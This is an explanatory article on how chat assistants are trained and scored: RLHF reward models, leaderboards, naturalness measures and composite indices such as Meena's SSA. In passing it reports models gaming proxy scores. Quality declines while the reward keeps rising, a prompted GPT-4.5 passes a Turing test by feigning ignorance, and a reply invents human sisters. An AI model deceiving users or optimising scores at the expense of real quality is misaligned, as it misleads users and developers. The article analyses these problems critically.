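# Developing AI assistants by metrics: composite scores for naturalness and conversational quality, and what goes wrong when they are optimised

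## How a chat assistant is trained, scored and released

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, usually through a chat window. Developers want assistants to hold good conversations, but nobody can measure the quality of a conversation directly. Developers instead use proxies, which are measurements that stand in for that quality, such as which of two answers a paid rater picks, how often users press a thumbs-up button, and how many people come back the following week.

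In metric-driven development, a team keeps or drops each change to a product according to whether chosen scores rise. Web companies worked this way long before chatbots. Developers of chat assistants also use some of the scores in training, where an algorithm adjusts the model to raise them.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Every chat assistant is built on a language model, a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the parameters so that the tokens that actually came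 next in the text get higher probabilities.

That stage produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. The Allen Institute for AI trained the same base model further to make Tülu 3 405B, which answered in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

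Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers usually start with instruction fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts the next token, but the text now consists of questions paired with good answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method most later teams copied, needed only about ten thousand such examples for this step. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers one token at a time, without marking one whole answer as better than another.

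People find it much easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one or define what makes it good, and the next stage of training relies on this. Lambert gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and then recommends rest. The advice is nearly the same. Many people would probably prefer the second reply, but hardly anyone could write a rule that a computer could use to identify it.

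### A score learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with raters, who each read a prompt and two answers and say which answer is better, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no middle option and so doesn't allow ties. Before training, developers usually discard how strongly the rater preferred an answer and keep only which one the rater chose. The chosen answer may still be wrong, if the other was worse.

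Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, a model that predicts which answers people prefer. It is normally a copy of the instruction-tuned language model with one small addition, a final layer that outputs a single number (the reward) for a prompt and answer together. To connect rewards to choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has reward $r_A$ and answer B has reward $r_B$, the Bradley-Terry model puts the chance that a rater prefers A at

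$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. An answer with a reward higher by 1 gets about 73%, and one with a reward higher by 2 gets about 88%. During training, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. The loss is about 0.13 if that probability was 88%, but about 2.1 if it was 12%, in which case the algorithm adjusts the parameters more to correct the error.

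The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the result. A reward of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself. A developer can infer from it that raters would probably prefer the answer to one with a reward of 6, but not that the answer is good.

Bradley and Terry's method suits a league, where a limited set of players meet again and again. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts that use with reward modelling, where the assumptions behind the formula are much less clear. A reward model has to score answers that no rater has compared with anything, by extending the patterns it learned from the comparisons it was trained on.

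Once developers have a reward model, they use it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the assistant's parameters so that the tokens in high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Nobody has to read the answers during this last stage, which is a great practical advantage because collecting human comparisons can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A trained reward model can score as many new answers as the developers' computing power allows.

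Left alone, the algorithm will follow the reward model's score wherever it leads, including to answers quite unlike any that raters compared. Developers hold it back with a penalty for drift. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and for each new answer they compare two probabilities: how likely the current model was to write it, and how likely the frozen copy would have been. An answer that the current model writes readily and the frozen copy would almost never have written costs a lot. The average of this gap (on a logarithmic scale, over the current model's own answers) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, and it equals zero when the two models behave identically. What the algorithm maximises is then

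$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence}$$

Developers choose β. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to where it started but leaves less room to increase its reward. If the current model is ten times as likely as the frozen copy to write a certain answer, and β is 0.1, the penalty subtracts about 0.23 from that answer's reward, because the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3. Lambert describes researchers as working out how to use a "KL budget", and lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters as signs that control has failed. The penalty limits how far training can move the model from the frozen copy, but it doesn't make the reward model's scores more accurate.

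Current training recipes go through many rounds and add reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. On these problems, the score closely matches what developers want. There is no such program for checking tone, tact or the right length of an answer, so developers still depend on people's preferences or on a model of them.

### Where the scores come from

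Paid raters are the oldest source. They can give each answer a mark, say from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful), or compare answers. Different raters may give the same answer different marks, which makes marks less informative than they look. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked only for comparisons in *Chatbot Arena* because, they said, they could not set a consistent grading standard for a large and mixed crowd.

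Their platform, now called Arena, is the best-known source of paired votes from the public. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that a model's reputation cannot sway the voter. Between April 2023 and January 2024, the site gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models. Chiang and colleagues found that these votes agreed well with the judgements of experts. However, the average conversation had only 1.3 turns, so most votes compared single answers, which makes the ranking a limited measure of *conversational* quality.

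Human judgement of either kind is slow, so developers now use an LLM judge for much of the work. This is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. In MT-Bench, an early test of this type, a model answers open-ended questions over several turns and a strong model such as GPT-4 grades the replies. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes LLM judging as a scalable approximation to human preferences that would otherwise be very costly to collect.

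*RUBICON* (Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues, 2024) describes one such judge. It was built from 100 real conversations in which programmers asked an assistant for help with a bug, each labelled by whether it had gone well. GPT-4 read the labelled conversations and wrote candidate rubrics, plain statements such as "the user explicitly thanks the assistant" or a complaint that the information was generic. A selection step kept the rubrics that best separated good conversations from bad. To score a new conversation, GPT-4 rates its agreement with each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Biyani and colleagues chose a verbal scale partly because they found language models inconsistent when asked directly for numbers. The software converts each rating to a number from 0 to 10, makes it negative if the statement is a complaint, and adds up the results. The gap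 in scores between good and bad conversations was nine times as wide as with three alternative sets of rubrics, and the method could label 84% of unlabelled conversations with a precision above 0.9. These results are good, but they come from a small sample in one narrow field, and LLM judges have biases.

The remaining signals come from the people who use the product. Some are deliberate, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or an emoji reaction in a messaging app. Others are by-products of use. Lambert mentions asking for the answer again, closing the tab and writing an angry message. Return visits, time spent and messages sent are also by-products, and scores built from them are called engagement metrics. All these signals are cheap and plentiful, and they come from people with real purposes, which paid raters mostly lack. But they are hard to interpret, because a user who closes the tab may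 have given up or may have found what they needed.

### What a rating on a public leaderboard means

The Bradley-Terry model comes back at this point in a different job. Here the things with a strength are whole assistants, and the data are the public's votes. Leaderboards put the strengths on a scale that looks like chess ratings. On that scale, the chance that a model with rating $R_A$ beats one with rating $R_B$ is

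$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

LMSYS, the research group that started the platform, announced a ranking based on this base-10 curve in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, 10 to that power is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64. A 200-point lead gives about 76%, and a 10-point lead about 51%. The starting level of about 1,000 is arbitrary, since here too only differences count.

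A second post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (December 2023), lists two real models almost exactly that far apart: GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and Claude 2.1 at 1118. LMSYS also explained why it had stopped using the method chess federations use, which updates both players' ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That method suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but most models stay fixed, so it makes more sense to fit all the votes at once, ignoring their order and counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The new method produced steadier ratings, but it required LMSYS to list different versions of a model separately. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was rated 49 points below the March version. LMSYS cautioned that although voters may have liked the newer version less, the mix of voters and prompts might also have changed over the summer.

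The gaps near the top of a leaderboard tend to be small, and rank order by itself makes them look much larger than they are. In the sample leaderboard for LMArena's ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1124 points and the tenth model has 1061. By the formula, the leader would win about 59% of votes against the tenth model. The second and third models are less than 5 points apart, and each score has a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

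### From a proposed change to a release

Teams use these scores in a loop that starts with a proposed change, such as a new batch of training data, another reward model, a different β, or a reworded system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation).

The next step is offline evaluation, in which the team runs the changed model on stored prompts before any user tries it. Programs, LLM judges or reward models grade the answers, and the team compares the results with those of the current version. This costs little, and a team can repeat it every day. Engineers call raising these scores bit by bit "hillclimbing". A careful team works on one set of tests and holds another back to check whether the gains carry over to questions it has not been working on. It also has to know how much noise, or chance variation, its scores contain. On most of the tests that the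 developers of the open model Olmo 3 examined, scores had a standard deviation of between 0.25 and 1.5 points even with the set-up held constant, so a half-point improvement might be due to chance. Lambert regards reducing this noise as a main benefit of better internal tests.

Some developers also test unreleased models with the public. According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies put several variants on the site under codenames, collect votes, and use the feedback to help decide which ones to continue with.

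The remaining versions go into an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one and compares what they do. Random assignment means the two groups differ systematically only in the version they use, so with enough users, a difference in behaviour can be attributed to the change. Microsoft built much of its search engine Bing this way. Dmitriev (2016) reported that Bing ran 300 to 500 experiments at any one time, with each variant reaching between a hundred thousand and several million people, sometimes tens of millions. Microsoft kept a tenth of users out of all experiments as a baseline.

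If the scores remain good, the company releases the new version to everyone and starts the cycle again. People still make the release decision, with their own checks and sign-offs. OpenAI described how it had decided to release its April 2025 GPT-4o update after the update went wrong.

### Why teams work this way

The best argument for metrics is that people have a poor record of judging ideas without them. Dmitriev told an audience in 2016 that "we are poor at assessing the value of our ideas", and the standard example comes from Bing. An employee proposed a simple change to the way the site displayed advertisements, but nobody thought much of it and it was left for months. When the team tested it, revenue rose by 12%, worth more than 100 million dollars a year in the United States alone. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on online experiments,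 adds that the key measures of user experience did not get significantly worse and that the team replicated the result several times. The problem is worse for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, because a developer can form an impression from a few hundred conversations but cannot know how the rest went.

Wins like that are rare, as defenders of testing acknowledge. Kohavi's *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, which draws on years of running such tests, puts typical progress at 0.1% to 1% per improvement, after a lot of work. Nobody would notice an effect that small without measuring it, but a large experiment can detect it. Small gains also compound, so fifty successive improvements of 0.5% produce a total gain of about 28%. A 2017 summary of the rules, published under the same title, reports that a slight change of colours on Bing added over $10 million a year.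 Colleagues doubted the result until it held in a trial with 32 million users. The summary also warns that a team looking only for small, safe gains may never try anything large.

An agreed metric also changes how teams settle disagreements. Tens or even hundreds of people may work on one model, each with opinions about what a good answer sounds like, and without a metric the highest-paid person's opinion tends to prevail. An agreed metric lets a junior engineer show that an idea works, and the discussion moves on to whether the test was fair.

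When the Allen Institute for AI released a second version of its small open model OLMoE, it changed only the later stages of training and left most of the original model as it was. The model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Lambert uses this example to show how much a team can improve one base model by steady tuning. Benchmarks of this kind mostly test knowledge and skill, so the higher score is little evidence that the model became better at conversation.

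Revenue, the measure in the Bing cases, is very nearly what a company wants, so a team that raises it has mostly succeeded. A reward model's score, a thumbs-up rate or a leaderboard rank is a much less direct measure of conversational quality. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the standard warning that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. In RLHF, according to Lambert, quality typically improves with the score at first, then declines while the score keeps rising.

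## What "natural" means when a conversation is scored

A team can't tell whether a score has stopped tracking a quality unless it knows what the quality is. In conversation the quality is often "naturalness", which can mean at least four things. A synthetic voice can sound like a person's. A written reply can read as if a person wrote it. A conversation can follow human habits, with speakers taking turns and responding to what the other said. A reply can also feel fitting and easy to follow, whether it comes from a person or a machine. A cash machine that displays "Please take your card" is natural in this last sense, though nobody mistakes it for a person.

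### Voices that sound human

The usual measure for synthetic speech is the mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners rate short recordings from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and researchers average the ratings.

Researchers don't all ask listeners to rate the same thing. *TTSDS2* (2025), which compares speech systems, tells listeners that naturalness includes whether the speech seems to come from a real speaker. *SpeechSplice* (2026) has listeners rate naturalness and acoustic quality together on one five-point scale and tells them not to judge pronunciation. A voice could therefore mispronounce a name in a way no person would and still earn a 5 on that scale.

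Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, tested how much the wording of instructions affects listeners' scores. They played the same recordings from three speech systems to separate groups of listeners and changed only the instructions. Listeners asked only how natural the recordings were rated a system called VITS highest, at 3.40. Those also told to consider fluency, intonation, distortion and noise gave it 2.95, which put it narrowly last. Those asked only about distortion gave it 3.98, which put it far ahead again. Each group had only nine listeners and some of the gaps were within the margin of error, so chance probably explains part of the change in ranking. But 51 of the 80 speech papers they surveyed didn't report their instructions, so readers can't tell what the scores in those papers measure.

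A recording's score also depends on the other recordings in the test, because listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) took the best 11 systems from a test of 187 and had new listeners rate only those. One system's score fell by 1.28 points, although its recordings hadn't changed. They also point out that published scores for the well-known system Tacotron 2 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Those tests differed in many ways, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but comparison with better systems may well be part of the reason for the drop.

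Even recordings of real people can get very different scores for naturalness. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, collected 15,360 ratings from 320 listeners, half of them native speakers of English and half of Japanese. Some of the clips were recordings of human speakers, altered only to remove noise. When the instructions asked only how natural these recordings sounded, native English listeners gave American speakers an average of 4.28 and Japanese speakers of English 2.75. Asking how *human-like* they sounded narrowed the gap to 3.95 against 2.89. Under both instructions, Japanese listeners rated the Japanese speakers higher than native English listeners did.

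All of these voices were human, so the listeners can't have been rating only whether a voice was human. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* describes one account in which people judge a voice by its distance from a typical human voice, and a real speaker can be far from typical. This matters for training because some developers now use programs that predict mean opinion scores as reward models. Onda and colleagues found that one widely used predictor also gave lower scores to stronger accents, and they warn that training on it could favour native accents without anyone choosing to do so.

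### Text that passes for a person's

For written conversation, the classic measure is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the standard version, an interrogator exchanges messages with two hidden partners, one human and one machine, and then says which is the human. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance. The 70% figure often associated with the test comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000, as *Who are you?* (2026) notes, and isn't a pass mark.

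Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 usable games of up to five minutes. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 56%. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that people were paying attention. It won 23% of its games.

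To do this, GPT-4.5 needed a prompt telling it to act as a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who mostly answers in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't know much about the world. When told only to convince the interrogator that it was human, it won 36% of its games. The software also delayed each message by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing. At that speed, a helpful answer of 100 words would take around three minutes.

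Few people would want an assistant like that, and the way interrogators judged their partners helps to explain why it won. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Some of the most accurate verdicts were based on a partner's lack of knowledge. A model can therefore do better on this test by hiding what it knows, so the pass rate is a poor target for a team whose users want answers.

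The test's format also affects the pass rate. In a simpler version, the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. *Who are you?* reports that OpenAI's older GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of such games with its best prompt. The fair comparison is with 66%, the rate at which real people passed, rather than with 50%. The language seems to matter less than some expected. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that Finnish was expected to make imitation harder, but the judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. A sample of 36 games can rule out only a large advantage for the judges.

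A pass also doesn't mean that a model writes the way people do. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) paired people's answers to questions about short stories with answers from GPT-5. Human judges did only slightly better than chance when asked to pick the human answer, and somewhat better when asked to pick the AI one. Yet a simple statistical model told the two apart with 92.5% accuracy, using features such as typing errors and punctuation density. GPT-5 also did far better than the human judges when it was used as a judge.

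Speech was harder to fake, at least for the systems of 2025. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 397 people listen to recorded conversations and judge whether one of the speakers was human or a machine. Listeners took the nine voice systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. In follow-up ratings, the systems came close to human level on memory and logic. The signs that gave them away included flat rhythm, misplaced stress and missing "ums" and breathing sounds. Listeners who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time and those who knew it least 64.2%, so the same voice could pass for human less often once the public is used to such systems.

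### Turn-taking and timing

The gap between speakers' turns in conversation is typically around 200 milliseconds, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*. Finding and preparing a word takes more than 600 milliseconds, so people must begin planning a reply while the other person is still talking. The pattern is similar across many languages, including sign languages, but communities differ. In Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language, about half of the silences in conversations lasted more than 0.9 seconds, and *Expanded transition spaces* gives an average gap of 0.75 seconds between question and answer. A voice assistant tuned to reply after 200 milliseconds might seem pushy to Garrwa speakers.

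Benchmarks for voice assistants measure these habits. The takeover rate is the share of cases in which the system starts a full turn. It should be low when the user has only paused for thought and high when the user has finished. Latency is the delay before the system replies. Other measures count backchannels, the small sounds such as "mm-hm" that show someone is listening. Developers of these tests haven't settled on common definitions, and *TurnBench* (2026) criticises each benchmark for drawing its own line between a backchannel, a filler and an interruption.

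In *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, Soltani and Boulianne (2026) ran recordings of real human conversations through the same scoring, an obvious check that benchmark developers often skip. After an interruption, people on Canadian French phone calls took an average of 1.59 seconds to respond. PersonaPlex, an English-language voice model, took 0.35 seconds on the same test. The benchmark rewards short delays, so the model beat the people on this measure. However, an LLM judge gave its replies 0.15 out of 5 for content, presumably because it was answering French speakers in English.

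*M3-DuplexBench* (2026) partly fixes the timing score by also reporting how far each of the model's delays is from the human delay in the same situation. If a person replied after 0.2 seconds, replies after 0.1 and 0.3 seconds are equally far off, so a model can't keep improving its score by replying faster. This measure still doesn't assess what the model said, so relevance needs its own score, such as the one Google built from raters' judgements of whether replies were sensible and specific.

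### Replies that are natural in one sense only

*HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) collects examples of replies with more and less human-like wording, and some of them show how the senses of "natural" differ. In one reply to "Hi, how are you doing today?", the speaker claims to be spending time with "my 4 sisters". Read aloud with an "um" at the start, this reply would do well on nearly every sense discussed so far. It sounds human, would help a model pass a Turing test, and is an ordinary answer to small talk. But it is false, because a language model has no sisters. The invention deceives users who don't know they are talking to software and is of no use to those who do.

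One model, when asked "how old are you?", answered that it was an AI and did not have a physical form. No person would say that, so the model would immediately fail a Turing test. But the answer is true and easy to understand, and it addresses the question better than the competing answer, "i am 30 years old".

One reply to a question about the dose of Levaquin, an antibiotic, begins "Oh, hey!" and says that the dosage can really depend. A friend might talk like this, and a rater who saw the reply without any context could reasonably call it natural. From a doctor it would be alarming, because the patient needs the usual dose for that infection and the chatty tone suggests the doctor hasn't looked it up. A rater can't judge whether the reply fits without knowing who is speaking and what the listener needs.

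Something similar happens with voices. Woszczyk, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Is Natural Always Appropriate?*, asked 150 native English speakers to rate five synthetic voices on how human-like they sounded and how convincing they were in a given role. When the role was a spontaneous speaker, the two ratings rose together, with a correlation of 0.40 (on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). When it was an AI assistant, the correlation was −0.44, so the more human-like a clip sounded, the less convincing listeners tended to find it. A voice called Kokoro, steady and a little robotic, did well as an assistant. Another, trained on raw conversation, did best as a spontaneous speaker but sounded too rough for an assistant.

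This is good evidence that human-likeness and fit are different qualities, but weaker evidence about what users want. A listener asked whether a voice is convincing *as an AI assistant* may rate a robotic voice highly because that is how assistants have always sounded. The same listener might still prefer a warmer voice at home.

### Whether users prefer human-like text

Many developers have assumed that people like assistants to talk like people. To check this on a large scale, Cheng and colleagues needed a way to score human-like tone without asking raters about every answer. Their measure, HumT, uses the small language model GPT-2 to estimate how likely a text $s$ is as something a person said, compared with something an "it" said:

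$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{"He said } s\text{"}) + P(\text{"She said } s\text{"})}{P(\text{"It said } s\text{"})}$$

"Hello!" gets a positive score, and a string of computer code gets a negative one. Four annotators judged samples of text, and their judgments agreed reasonably well with the scores.

The researchers then applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples from five collections of human preferences, including early votes from Chatbot Arena. In every collection, the preferred answers were less human-like on average than the rejected ones, though the gap was small, at most around 4%. Greetings were the main exception. There, the preferred answers scored about 3% higher, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

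Voters may have been choosing the better answer rather than the tone that came with it. Several of the published example pairs compare a strong model with a weak one, such as GPT-4 with Falcon 40B. The stronger model does the task, while the weaker one offers pleasantries or asks what the user meant.

In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 500 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was also the less human-like one. People then compared its answers with the original model's. They chose the less human-like version 40% of the time and the original 36%, a difference too small to show a preference. Some liked the plainer answers because they were shorter and contained no pretence of feelings, while others found the original friendlier. This suggests that human-like wording can be reduced without putting people off, at least for general questions. Emotional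 support may be different, since Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people seeking it favoured more empathetic language.

### Construct validity

Psychologists call a quality that nobody can measure directly, such as a personality trait, a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that its score supports claims about the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The review excluded audio benchmarks, so it doesn't directly cover speech ratings, but its advice also applies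 to them.

Two standard validity checks are easy to apply to naturalness. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains them with mathematics benchmarks. Different tests of mathematical reasoning should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of something else (discriminant validity). Suppose a team uses "naturalness" for both human-likeness and fit in an assistant's voice. The two ratings have a correlation of −0.44, so they fail the convergent check badly, and the team would do better to give them separate names.

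HumT does poorly on the discriminant check. On text from language models, it correlated at 0.87 with a companion score for social closeness, which measures whether a text sounds like something a friend or partner said. The two scores may measure much the same thing, so when users prefer text with low HumT, it is hard to tell whether they object to a human-like tone or a familiar one.

Bean and colleagues also advise developers to measure only the construct. Cheng and colleagues found a failure to do this in RewardBench, a common test for reward models. In one set of mathematics questions, 94% of the wrong answers contained the word "I" and almost none of the right ones did. A model could score well there by avoiding the first person, without being able to check the mathematics. In the benchmark's chat section, the favoured answers were the more human-like ones, with openings such as "Sure,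 I can help with that!".

### The case for a vague score

People who work with these ratings could fairly reply that a score can be useful without a precise definition. Doctors ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10 without a theory of pain. If raters largely agree, and the ratings predict something that matters, a team can use them to choose between versions before anyone settles the definition.

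There is decent evidence for this. Onda and colleagues ran every recording through several speech-processing methods. The scores changed with the instructions and the listeners, but the order of the methods stayed mostly the same. Cooper and Yamagishi found that listeners who heard only good systems still gave more high marks than low ones, so they kept some absolute sense of quality. Such ratings were probably good enough for most of the history of synthetic speech, because when one voice buzzes and another doesn't, the smoother one scores higher whether listeners think they are rating human-likeness, audio quality or fit.

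The defence is weaker near the top of the scale. Among the 11 best systems in Cooper and Yamagishi's study, the rank correlation between the original test and the final one was only 0.31. Most of those systems scored too close together in the original test for their order to mean much. Agreement between raters can also be poor. In the study by Woszczyk and colleagues, it was about 0.2 for the synthetic voices, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A large panel can still give a stable average when raters disagree, but that average may reflect the views of few of them.

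How well automatic scores predict listeners' ratings depends on what the voice is for. Woszczyk and colleagues compared listeners' ratings with the output of two popular programs that predict speech quality. The programs' scores correlated at about 0.35 with how convincing a voice was as an assistant, and at −0.47 or lower with how convincing it was as a spontaneous speaker. A team could use these programs as a rough filter when choosing a voice to read out calendar reminders, but the same filter would tend to reject the voices that listeners found most convincing in casual conversation.

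## How several scores become one index

A team that scores human-likeness and fit separately can still release only one version of its assistant. If one version sounds more human and another suits its role better, someone has to decide which difference matters more. With a composite index, the team decides in advance by choosing a formula that combines the scores into one number.

### Rescale, weight, combine

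People have long used composite indices to rank countries. To build one, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, followed the 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*. Its staff started from an agreed concept, chose variables relevant to it, took experts' advice on the weights and ran statistical checks on the result. The arithmetic is simple by comparison. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration* scales its source data into comparable metrics and then aggregates them tier by tier, and a chatbot index works in much the same way.

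Rescaling comes first because raw scores have different units. A reply delay is in seconds, a voice rating runs from 1 to 5, and a task success rate is a percentage. The team can set the worst observed score to 0 and the best to 100, or convert each score to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average. Each rescaled score $x_i$ then gets a weight $w_i$, with all the weights adding up to 1. The most common index is the weighted arithmetic mean:

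$$\text{index} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

The weights in this formula determine how much of one quality makes up for a loss in another. If accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and friendliness 0.4, an assistant that loses two points of accuracy can restore its index score by gaining three points of friendliness. Whether that is a fair trade depends partly on how the scores were rescaled, since a point of friendliness may be much easier to gain than a point of accuracy.

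With a geometric mean, the team multiplies the scores and takes a root (the square root for two scores). Low scores then count for more, and a zero on any quality makes the whole index zero. The strictest option is the minimum, where the index equals the worst score, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for a low one.

### Meena and a bot that only says "I don't know"

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Crowd workers judged whether each of its replies made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. When someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The index, called the sensibleness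 and specificity average (SSA), is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

The researchers included specificity because sensibleness alone is easy to achieve. To show this, they built a bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a language model trained for conversation. The table gives the scores on a fixed set of 1,477 short conversations, along with three ways of combining them.

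| | Sensible | Specific | Arithmetic mean (SSA) | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial bot | 70 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| DialoGPT | 62 | 39 | 51 | 49 | 39 |
| People | 94 | 69 | 82 | 81 | 69 |

In live conversations, people did slightly better, with 97% and 75%. Their average of 86 became the paper's "human level".

DialoGPT's lead over the trivial bot depends on the weights. The trivial bot is 8 points more sensible and DialoGPT is 39 points more specific, so they tie when sensibleness counts 39/8, or about 4.9, times as much as specificity. If the two weights sum to 1, sensibleness then has a weight of about 0.83. With any higher weight, the trivial bot scores higher than DialoGPT, even though it can say only two things.

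A geometric mean gives zero to the trivial bot, whose replies are never specific, as long as specificity has any weight. Taking the minimum of sensibleness and specificity also gives it zero. But Adiwardana and colleagues counted every nonsensical reply as unspecific, so specificity can never exceed sensibleness, and the minimum always equals specificity. A team using the minimum would therefore not raise its score by turning nonsense into sensible but unspecific replies.

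Rescaling can change the result as much as the weights can. Suppose a team compares only the two bots and rescales each score so that the worse bot gets 0 and the better one 100. The trivial bot then gets 100 for sensibleness and 0 for specificity, DialoGPT gets the reverse, and both average 50. If the team adds people to the comparison, the trivial bot's average drops to 12.5 and DialoGPT's to 28, although neither bot has changed.

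The labels behind SSA were noisy but usable. Workers agreed with one another 76% of the time about sensibleness and 66% about specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. But five workers labelled each reply, and the index had a standard deviation of only one or two points when the researchers ran the evaluation seven times with fresh replies from the same model.

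The researchers also checked SSA against ratings of whether a reply looked like something a person might say. The two measures matched closely across the chatbots they tested. But SSA leaves out a lot. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot that its makers optimised for long-term engagement, scored only 31, although volunteers reported that it showed empathy and personality. The test put XiaoIce at a disadvantage because most volunteers shared one account, but even a fair test using SSA would not have measured its empathy.

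### Whether a better predictor is a better talker

Paying people to label every reply is slow, so the researchers looked for an automatic score that moved with SSA. They found one in perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ to the $N$ tokens that actually came next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

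A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. The best version of Meena reached 10.2 with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens.

Across versions of Meena, a straight line relating perplexity to SSA in live conversations accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA ($R^2 = 0.93$). The best version scored 72. Adiwardana and colleagues inferred that a human-level score of 86 was "potentially within reach" if they could lower perplexity further, but acknowledged that the trend might not continue.

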